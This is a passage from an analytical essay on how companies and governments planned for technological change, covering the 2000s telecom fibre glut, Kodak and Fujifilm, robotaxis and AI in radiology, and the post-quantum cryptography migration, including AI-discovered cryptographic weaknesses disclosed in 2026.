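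The claim had some basis, since traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 before returning to yearly doubling. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the Commerce Department's figure through another company's white paper to UUNET, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. A carrier can double its capacity without any increase in traffic, and Odlyzko pointed out in a second message that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network.

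Some builders expected capacity to create its own traffic. Switzerland's academic network is a small test of that idea. At the end of 1998 it tripled the capacity of a badly congested link to the United States. Traffic jumped briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate, which averaged 88 percent a year over almost five years.

Most carriers kept their traffic figures secret, and Odlyzko conceded that the evidence for his estimate was often circumstantial. But the estimate was public before most of the spending took place, and other analysts reached similar results by different methods. Gasman (2005) recalls in *Who Killed Telecom?* that clients found his consulting firm's forecasts far too pessimistic, although those forecasts did not predict the crash either. The true growth rate was therefore knowable in Courtney and colleagues' sense, at least to within about a factor of two, and the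 popular figure was wrong by much more.

### The glut

In *Technology manias*, Odlyzko (2008) puts real investment in the American boom at about $150 billion. Companies borrowed much of the money by selling high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. A fund manager told the Federal Communications Commission's *En Banc Hearing* (2002) that at the peak over 30 percent of the new money in such bonds went to telecommunications. The commission's chairman, Powell (2002), said in *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* that by some estimates the industry owed nearly $1 trillion by mid-2002.

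In June 2001 only 5 percent of the fibre in the ground was lit, meaning in use, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. That figure makes the planning look worse than it was, because digging a trench costs far more than the fibre, so it is sensible for a carrier to lay spare strands and empty pipes while the trench is open. Carriers argued at the time that only lit fibre should count as supply.

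Prices are better evidence of a glut. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million two years later. Once a cable is in place, carrying another customer's data costs almost nothing, so a company with interest to pay will accept a very low price rather than leave the line empty. Analysts at Morgan Stanley thought prices might fall 60 percent in 2001, after a similar fall the year before. If traffic doubles while prices fall 60 percent, a carrier that sold 100 units at $1 sells 200 at 40 cents, and its revenue drops from $100 to $80.

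Waiting for demand to catch up with capacity would have done little to help. Powell cited estimates that capacity had grown 500-fold. Traffic would grow that much in two and a half years if it doubled every 100 days. If it doubled every year, it would take nine years, and by then an unpaid debt at 10 percent interest would have more than doubled.

Telecommunications companies accounted for about a quarter of the dollar value of American corporate bond defaults in 2001, according to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. The Global Treasurer's *Global Bond Default Rate Declined In July, Gradual Improvement Expected* (2002) reported that WorldCom defaulted on $23.2 billion of bonds in July 2002, the largest corporate bond default until then. WorldCom had been hiding its losses with false accounts. High-yield telecommunications bonds that defaulted in 2002 were worth about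 16 cents on the dollar. Shareholders across the industry had lost some $2 trillion in two years, and nearly 500,000 people had lost their jobs.

Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, forecast traffic correctly but still failed. Its business plan assumed that demand would double each year and that a shortage of cable-laying ships, permits and undersea fibre would keep competitors out. Competitors entered the market anyway, many of them expecting tenfold growth, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. Its expansion into networks on land had added to its troubles.

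Gasman blames the regulators more than the forecast. The commission gave new local telephone companies cheap access to the established companies' lines, and in his view this crowded the market until it collapsed. This reasonably explains the number of local competitors, but it works less well for long-distance and undersea networks, whose owners had built their own lines, and for companies outside the United States.

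### Who got the value

At the commission's hearing in October 2002, the Yale economist Barry Nalebuff said that the builders had been "way wrong" about demand, but that this was all right because the capacity would still be there when demand came. He saw no need for a subsidy to speed up demand. If the industry wanted people to use fast connections, he said, it could offer them films and music, roughly as YouTube and Netflix did a few years later.

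By then many of the networks had new owners. In 2004 VSNL, an Indian telephone company in the Tata group, agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the American conglomerate Tyco well over $2 billion. VSNL could profit at prices that would have ruined Tyco. Google bought and leased unused fibre, and by about 2009 it carried most of its search and video traffic on its own network.

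Investors and society can lose very different amounts. European mobile operators paid governments about $150 billion in 2000 for licences to use radio frequencies. Shareholders lost much of that money, but it went to taxpayers and the frequencies existed either way, so society as a whole lost little. When a carrier sells capacity below cost, customers likewise gain at least part of what its lenders lose. But laying a cable uses up labour and materials, and society loses these if nobody needs the cable.

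How much of the American fibre was wasted in this second sense is disputed. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* says that carriers eventually used all the dark fibre from the boom. Odlyzko considers about $100 billion of long-haul fibre a waste, apart from some indirect benefits. Much of it probably never carried any data, because better fibre was available by the time traffic caught up. Carriers pulled some of that newer fibre through the empty pipes, so the trenches may have kept their value better than the glass. (Most of the money in an AI data centre goes on chips, which age faster than either.)

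### Kodak's early warning

Kodak, the American company that dominated photographic film, is the usual example of a firm that moved too late. In December 1975 one of its engineers, Steven Sasson, took a picture with a digital camera he had built largely from spare parts. The camera weighed 3.6 kilograms and took 23 seconds to record a 10,000-pixel black-and-white image on a cassette for viewing on a television. When managers asked how long digital photography would take to compete with film, Sasson guessed 15 to 20 years.

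In 1981 Sony demonstrated an electronic camera, and Kodak asked its head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, to study the threat. Barabba's team looked at the cost of the equipment, the quality of the pictures and whether the devices would work together, and concluded that digital photography could replace film but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare. Another Kodak manager, Larry Matteson, had written in 1979 that the military would switch first, then professional photographers, and the general public by 2010.

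These were very good forecasts. If anything, Barabba's was early, since worldwide demand for colour film kept growing until about 2000.

Kodak did use some of the time to develop digital products. It made a sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986 and sold a digital camera to news photographers from 1991 for about $20,000. A Harvard Business School case study puts Kodak's spending on digital research at $5 billion by 1993.

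But Kodak also kept investing in film. It spent several hundred million dollars on Advantix, a film system launched in 1996 that recorded digital information alongside each picture, and in 1998 it committed about $1 billion to film manufacturing in China. Few Chinese households owned a camera, so film seemed to have decades of growth ahead there, but many households went straight to digital cameras and phones. By 1998 Kodak had known for 17 years what might replace film and was already selling digital cameras to consumers, so its investment in China is harder to excuse than its caution in the 1980s.

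### Why the forecast did not save the company

Matteson later told *The Economist* that Kodak made about 70 cents on each dollar of film sales and could expect at most five cents from digital, so it needed at least $14 of digital sales to replace the profit from $1 of film. Each year that customers kept using film was worth a great deal to Kodak, and a manager who hurried them to digital would have reduced the company's profits to build a much less profitable business.

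Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, rejects the idea that the company ignored digital photography. In a 2016 article, he argued that film had been profitable because it was so difficult to make. A factory had to coat many thin layers of chemicals onto a moving sheet in the dark, and only a few companies could do it well. Any electronics firm, however, could buy the parts of a digital camera and assemble them. Shih has his own record to defend, but Kodak's results support him. It was the leading seller of digital cameras in the United States in 2005, but the cameras were not very profitable. In 2001, according to the Harvard case study, Kodak had lost about $60 on each one.

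Kodak had foreseen the end of film but misjudged the form photography would take afterwards. It hoped to earn the money back on prints, as it always had. In 2001 it bought a photo-sharing website, Ofoto, which it used mainly to sell prints, and it later brought out its own inkjet printers. But people were happy to look at pictures on screens, and phones then began to replace digital cameras as well. Worldwide shipments of digital cameras peaked at about 120 million in 2010 and had halved by 2013.

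The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Since 2003 it had closed 13 factories and cut 47,000 jobs. Its shareholders got nothing, and about 56,000 retired employees and family members lost their health coverage. Its digital patents had earned about $3 billion in licence fees, but it sold them during the bankruptcy for only $527 million, about a quarter of its advisers' estimate.

### Fujifilm's chemistry

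Fujifilm, Kodak's Japanese competitor, faced the same collapse with much the same skills. It also sold digital cameras, but it looked for other products that could use its expertise in chemistry. The clear plastic that had supported its photographic film could protect the light filters in flat screens, and by 2010 materials for such screens brought in roughly ¥200 billion a year. Fujifilm knew about collagen, the source of the gelatin in film, and had long studied chemicals that stop colours from fading. It used both kinds of knowledge in a line of skin creams from 2007. In 2008 it bought the drug company Toyama Chemical.

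Fujifilm's sales rose from about ¥1.4 trillion in the year to March 2001 to ¥2.2 trillion in the year to March 2012, while colour film's share of sales fell from about a fifth to about 1 percent. Over roughly the same period, Kodak's sales fell from $14 billion to $6 billion.

Fujifilm's total sales overstate how well its new products replaced film. In 2001 the company paid about ¥160 billion to raise its share of Fuji Xerox, a maker of office copiers, from half to three-quarters, and began counting all of that firm's sales as its own. Copiers and related services supplied nearly ¥1 trillion of the later total. Without them, Fujifilm's sales would have been about ¥1.2 trillion, somewhat less than before film collapsed. The company also cut about 5,000 jobs in its photographic business in 2006. Its new products replaced most of the sales it had lost, which was still a far better result than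 Kodak's.

Kodak had tried something similar earlier. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for Sterling, a drug company, because it thought Kodak's chemists could help develop medicines. Sterling produced few new drugs, and Kodak sold it in pieces in 1994. That year Kodak also spun off Eastman Chemical to its shareholders, partly to reduce its debts. Eastman Chemical had begun as a supplier of chemicals for film and by then made plastics and fibres for many industries. In 2011 its sales were $7.2 billion, more than Kodak's. Shareholders who had kept both stocks still owned part of a valuable business after Kodak's bankruptcy, but Kodak's employees and pensioners had no claim on it.

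## Self-driving cars and AI in radiology, 2012–2026

The Pentagon began work on a self-driving vehicle almost thirty years before 2012. By that year Google's test cars had covered some 300,000 miles with a person ready to take over, and Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, predicted that ordinary people could use such cars within five years. Much of the progress came from machine learning, in which a program improves as it processes examples. Researchers could use the same methods to read medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. As of 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, and hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

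### The promises for 2020

Engineers grade self-driving cars on a scale from 0 to 5. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over but works only in certain places or weather, while a level 5 car has no such limits. Axios' *The race to the finish for self-driving cars* (2017) and Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017) collected the carmakers' targets. Google's date comes from a 2015 talk by the head of its self-driving project, which Business Insider reported.

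| Company | Target | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2017 | A drive from California to New York with nobody touching the controls |
| General Motors | 2018 | Thousands of self-driving electric cars in test fleets |
| Google | 2020 | A fully driverless car |
| Toyota | 2020 | Cars that join and leave highways and change lanes by themselves |
| Renault-Nissan | 2020 | Cars that cross city junctions without the driver's help |
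| BMW | 2021 | Highly and fully automated cars in mass production |
| Ford | 2021 | A level 4 car in large numbers, for ride-hailing |
| Honda | 2025 | A level 4 car on the market |

Some of these promises were more modest than they sounded. Toyota's promise covered only highways, and Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault-Nissan, told an interviewer that a truly driverless car would probably take until 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Self-driving car timeline for 11 top automakers*.

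The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of 20 such predictions by executives, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) found that none of the 18 had come true. His count is strict because he does not accept a car as driverless if remote employees sometimes help it. By a looser standard, Google was on time. In October 2020 its self-driving company, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix.

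Ford made some of the most specific plans. Its August 2016 press release, reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Ford, which then had about 30 test cars, invested $75 million in a maker of laser sensors, bought an Israeli computer-vision company and planned to double its staff of about 130 in Palo Alto. In February 2017 it committed $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a start-up only a few months old.

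General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 and later planned to build the Origin, a driverless shuttle, at Hamtramck, the Detroit plant it had filled with robots in 1985. GM stopped work on the Origin in 2024, but the plant also made electric trucks and stayed open.

Governments committed much less. Nevada authorised self-driving cars in 2011, and by November 2017, 21 states and Washington, D.C. had passed laws on them, though some of these laws only ordered a study, according to Stinnesbeck's *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Most cities did nothing. For *Are Cities Prepared for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Freemark, Hudson and Zhao (2019) surveyed officials in 120 cities and read the plans of the 25 largest. CityLab's *Why Aren't Cities Getting Ready for AVs* reported that only 36 percent of those 25 had a general plan that mentioned self-driving cars.

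Waiting did the cities little harm, since the cars came late and a street plan drawn up for 2020 might have assumed they would be privately owned rather than taxis. But it left some cities with little influence. In 2023 California's regulator let driverless taxis operate throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials.

### Uber, Argo and Cruise

Uber feared that a competitor without drivers to pay would undercut its fares, so in 2015 it hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University to start a self-driving unit. In March 2018 one of the unit's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee meant to be supervising the car was looking at a phone.

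Investors still backed Uber's self-driving unit in 2019, when Toyota, the parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund put in $1 billion at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to another start-up, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora. Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020) states that in return Uber, the unit's other investors and its staff would together own about 40 percent of Aurora. Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020) reported that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. Forty percent of that, less Uber's $400 million, is $3.6 billion, so the unit had lost about half its value in under two years.

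Uber had thought it needed to own self-driving technology, but it already had a network of customers that an owner of the technology would want. That network kept its value, and people in Austin and Atlanta now book Waymo's cars through the Uber app.

The self-driving company Argo AI shut down in October 2022, when it employed more than 2,000 people. Volkswagen had joined Ford as an investor in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and a self-driving unit valued at $1.6 billion. Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*, reported that Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's finance chief expected a return to take more than five years. According to Ford's *Earnings Call Transcript*, companies had by then put an estimated $100 billion or more into level 4 driving, and nobody had found a way to make it profitable at scale. Ford hired about 550 of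 Argo's staff to work on driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

Ford correctly predicted in its 2016 plan that driverless cars would arrive as taxis in limited areas, but it misjudged the timing and decided it could not afford to wait.

General Motors kept its robotaxi business, Cruise, going for two more years. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, had counted on $50 billion of revenue from Cruise by 2030, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's revenue since 2016 at under $500 million and its operating losses at more than $10 billion.

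In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her 20 feet. Regulators accused Cruise of withholding important details (Mathews, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024). California suspended its permit, and Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road. It later agreed to a $500,000 fine over its account of the crash (6abc, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, 2024).

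Cruise was testing again when its owner, GM, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It moved Cruise's engineers to Super Cruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and was already available on more than 20 models.

### Waymo's expansion

Google started its project in 2009 and had funded it for eleven years when the Phoenix service opened. Waymo then added San Francisco and Los Angeles, followed by Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It promised five more cities for 2026 and exceeded that target, serving 14 cities by September. The newest were Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

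Waymo usually admits a limited number of riders before it opens a city to everyone. Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio reached that point on 14 October. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas later that month.

Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The same data show that the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Those miles use electricity and wear out the cars but bring in no revenue, so an investor can't tell from a record number of rides whether the business makes money.

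Waymo's safety record is good. In a study published in 2025, the company's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so the study covered too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths. The cars still make mistakes no careful driver would. Waymo had to correct its software in December 2025 after cars in Austin repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

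That same month, a power cut in San Francisco showed how much Waymo's cars rely on people. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. That day they passed more than 7,000 dark lights, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks notes that Waymo also pays people around $20 to do small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

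### Why Waymo survived

Nobody earned a profit from driverless taxis in those years, so a company could continue only as long as somebody was willing to cover its losses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could tolerate a long delay because its advertising business was very profitable. Zoox, the other American company with driverless taxis on the road at the start of 2026, belongs to Amazon. But a rich parent did not guarantee success, as General Motors also spent billions over eight years without succeeding.

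Cruise also began with part of one city, so a narrow operating area does not by itself explain why Waymo fared differently. The two companies differed more in how fast they expanded. In 2023 Cruise was testing or starting service in more than ten cities, while Waymo concentrated on three. Waymo's backers committed money long before anyone knew whether the taxis would be profitable, but the company committed to cities in stages.

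Safety conduct matters because a driverless taxi company needs a permit. Cruise lost its permit largely because regulators no longer trusted what it told them. Had Cruise kept their trust, General Motors might have kept funding it, though GM's stated reasons for stopping would still have applied. Argo closed without any comparable scandal. With so few companies to compare, one can conclude only that patient investors kept a company in business, that honesty with regulators let it keep its permit, and that Waymo had both.

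### Hinton's advice and the demand for radiologists

Hinton said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that it was obvious machine learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so people should stop training radiologists immediately.

The forecast about machines was reasonable. A year later a Stanford program outperformed the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in a set of chest X-rays, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared around a thousand AI products for radiology.

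Training programmes ignored the advice. American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Some students took the warning seriously, though. In a survey of 322 Canadian medical students published in 2019, about two-thirds expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists. One in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of AI.

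Those who turned away from radiology gave up a well-paid career. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the health service had 29 percent fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024. Hospitals also lack the technologists who operate the scanners, which limits how many scans anyone can read, with or without AI. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports a shortage of 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

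Radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36 percent of their time reading images, according to researchers who followed them in 2012. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, supervise scans, teach, and perform procedures such as biopsies. Hinton could have avoided his error about jobs, though not his error about dates, by checking these figures, which existed before he spoke. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

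Tools that flag possible abnormalities can also slow a department down, because radiologists have to sort the real ones from the false alarms, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists' time comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

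Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. The rest were diagnosed between screenings and were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Earlier results from the trial showed 44 percent fewer readings. If a tenth of mammograms need two readers and the rest need one, 100 women require 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45 percent. The saving came from removing a second reader, so a country like the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, could not expect the same from this method.

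Even a saving that large would not eliminate a radiology department's need for radiologists. If AI cut the time spent reading images by 44 percent, and reading takes 36 percent of a radiologist's time, it would free about 16 percent of the working week. If demand for radiologists' work grew by 4 percent a year, it would fill that time in less than five years.

### The next training cohort

An American who starts medical school in 2026 will finish training as a radiologist in 2035 at the earliest, after four years of medical school, a year as an intern and four years of specialist training. If the United States had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists for five years, it would have gone without more than 5,000 new radiologists, equal to at least a tenth of the number it has now, and would have needed most of a decade to replace them.

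That is a strong argument against closing programmes because of a forecast, but weak evidence that the next ten years will resemble the last. The tools of 2016 recognised one or two conditions, but some current ones draft a whole report. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez thought most jobs reasonably safe as long as AI did not become something like general intelligence, and a student who will begin work in 2035 has to consider that it might.

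Training too few radiologists would make patients wait longer for results, while training too many would mostly hurt young doctors, who often owe about $200,000 and would have to retrain. But a medical degree can lead to many specialties, and students do not choose one until near the end of medical school, so those entering in 2026 can watch how the technology develops for about three more years before deciding.

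Radiology training programmes can change what they teach sooner than they can change how many trainees they admit. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors can safely hand a task to a machine only if they understand the task well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Trainees therefore still need to practise reading scans unaided, even as software takes over more of the routine ones.

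Programmes could also name a trigger for cutting places, such as regulators allowing software to report common scans without a doctor. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for a product that does this for chest X-rays, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence.

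## Replacing the internet's cryptography, 2015–2026

Cryptographers design the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. They have spent a decade preparing for a large quantum computer, which, unlike the machines carmakers and hospitals planned for, they expect an enemy to use. Such a computer would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, and it could break much of the cryptography on the internet. Nobody had announced one big enough to do this by December 2026, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government and helps protect its secret networks, had already said in August 2015 that it would move those networks to new methods.

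### Public keys and quantum computers

A browser and a bank need a shared secret to scramble their messages, but they have to agree on it over a line that anyone may be tapping. Public-key cryptography lets them do this. The bank publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. A related method produces digital signatures. A phone maker signs an update with its private key, and each phone uses the public key to check that the update is genuine.

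The two keys are mathematically related, so the system is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. RSA, one of the two common kinds, relies on multiplication being easier than factoring. Most people can multiply 53 by 61 on paper, but finding those two factors from 3,233 takes much longer. A typical RSA key contains a 617-digit number, and nobody has publicly shown how to factor one. The other kind uses a calculation on elliptic curves that is also easy to do and hard to undo.

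In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could undo both calculations by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15, which leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1 that repeat in a cycle of four. Raising 2 to half the cycle's length gives 2 squared, or 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could.

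An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are already recording messages for this purpose. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent, because a machine built in 2035 could read an email recorded in 2020 but could not forge a signature in time to fool anyone in 2020.

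### When preparation is already late

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the planning problem to an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the cryptography, and *z* the years until somebody can break the present kind. An institution is already late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose that in 2015 a hospital handles records that must stay secret for 15 years, needs eight years to replace its cryptography, and expects an attack to become possible in 20 years. Fifteen plus eight is 23, three more than 20, so the hospital would finish three years too late. An eavesdropper who had saved the records it sent between 2020 and 2023 could read them from 2035, before their 15 years were up. A shop that also needed eight years, but whose orders had to stay secret for only one, could wait 11 years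 before starting.

Nobody knew *z*. In 2015 Mosca put the chance of a quantum computer breaking a typical RSA key at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. Institutions had better evidence about *y*. In 2005 researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data is unaltered, but the main browsers did not stop accepting website certificates based on it until 2017. A hospital that needed 12 years to replace its own cryptography could safely delay only if it was confident that no attack would appear for 27 years.

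The inequality leaves out cost. In 2024 the White House estimated that federal agencies would spend about $7.1 billion by 2035 on replacing their cryptography, not counting national security systems. If no attack ever came, most of that spending would prove unnecessary, though some of the equipment would have needed replacing anyway.

### The search for new standards

In December 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the American government, invited anyone in the world to propose replacements. It accepted 69 proposals for the first round. These "post-quantum" methods run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Most used one of five kinds of mathematics:

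- lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions
- codes for correcting errors in data
- systems of equations with many unknowns
- hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint
- maps between elliptic curves

Developing the candidates in parallel cost a tiny fraction of what the Manhattan Project's rival factories did. Each candidate consisted of a paper and some computer code, and universities and companies did much of the work at their own expense. They also had good reason to look for faults in one another's designs.

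Researchers found serious flaws in some of the candidates NIST was considering. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed how to break a version of Rainbow, a finalist based on systems of equations, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, which used maps between elliptic curves, in about an hour on a single processor core. The idea behind SIKE had been public for 11 years, and NIST had picked it for further study only weeks before the break.

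Google and the network company Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019. They used it in a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The old method still protected those connections after SIKE failed.

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, for agreeing on a shared secret, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, makes much larger signatures but relies only on hash functions, so it offers some protection if someone breaks the lattice schemes. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, and expected to finish that standard in 2027.

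NIST was considering more signature methods, including HAWK. In July 2026 an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the work took about 60 hours and affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new ones. His argument holds for a candidate like HAWK, which NIST can reject, but not for a method that millions of machines already use.

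Governments set deadlines for moving to the new standards. The United States originally aimed to finish by 2035, but an executive order in June 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies up to 2030, as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Google had chosen 2029 for its own systems. A separate American rule requires new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Buying equipment that already uses the new methods is usually cheaper than replacing the old ones later, and an agency may keep equipment bought in 2026 for well over a decade.

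### December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The same day, eight technology companies supported faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

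Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies moved their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

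Many people confused these findings with lattice research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, assessed the published work.

| | Published lattice research | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What it concerns | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography already in use, but not the new standards |
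| What outsiders can check | The full papers | Almost nothing |
| Danger in December 2026 | No practical attack | No immediate threat, according to both companies and the American and British governments |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the undisclosed findings from the Americans through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse warned organisations not to treat it as optional.

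The secrecy gives defenders time but makes it harder to decide what to replace first. NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms either. It expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks this referred only to the published lattice research. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on the two companies' word that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect the new standards. The NSA's conduct supports the claim, since the agency knows about the findings and still wants America's most sensitive networks to adopt those standards.

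Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, also worries that frightened organisations will rush. Programmers had years to plan and test their repairs before 2000, when many old programs were expected to misread the date. A hurried change to cryptography could cost more and take important systems offline. Britain's decision to keep its timetable looks sensible for most organisations if the official assessment of the danger is right. The NSA has a stronger case for haste on military networks, which carry information that must stay secret for decades and attract the attackers most able to exploit a difficult weakness.

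### An unexpected source of danger

The planners had made a form error by preparing for a new kind of computer, when the warning that led governments to speed up in December 2026 came from AI models doing mathematics. The preparation was still useful because it replaced the vulnerable mathematics, and a bank that has stopped using a weak method is safe from anyone who learns to break it, by whatever means. The inequality also still applies, since *z* can stand for the arrival of any successful attack.

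An organisation that had decided to begin replacing its cryptography once a quantum computer reached a certain size would have been waiting for the wrong event. It would have started its inventory of old cryptography in December 2026, when everyone else wanted the same specialists.

The size of the form error depends on whether exploiting the discovery requires a quantum computer, which Whitehouse declined to say. If it does, the planners were right about the kind of machine and AI has only made a smaller one sufficient, so their mistake would be closer to a timing error. The American agencies described the threat as additional to existing concerns about quantum computing, which does not settle the question.

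The planners were also lucky. They chose new mathematics because Shor's method could not break it, but that did not guarantee it would resist other kinds of attack. The lattice research published on 30 November shows how the same AI models might have weakened the replacements. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks are much faster, though still far too slow to be practical. But the research also found that enlarging such methods in a certain way would increase their security more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the real standards. Anthropic said it had become somewhat less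 confident in the long-term security of the mathematics behind them.

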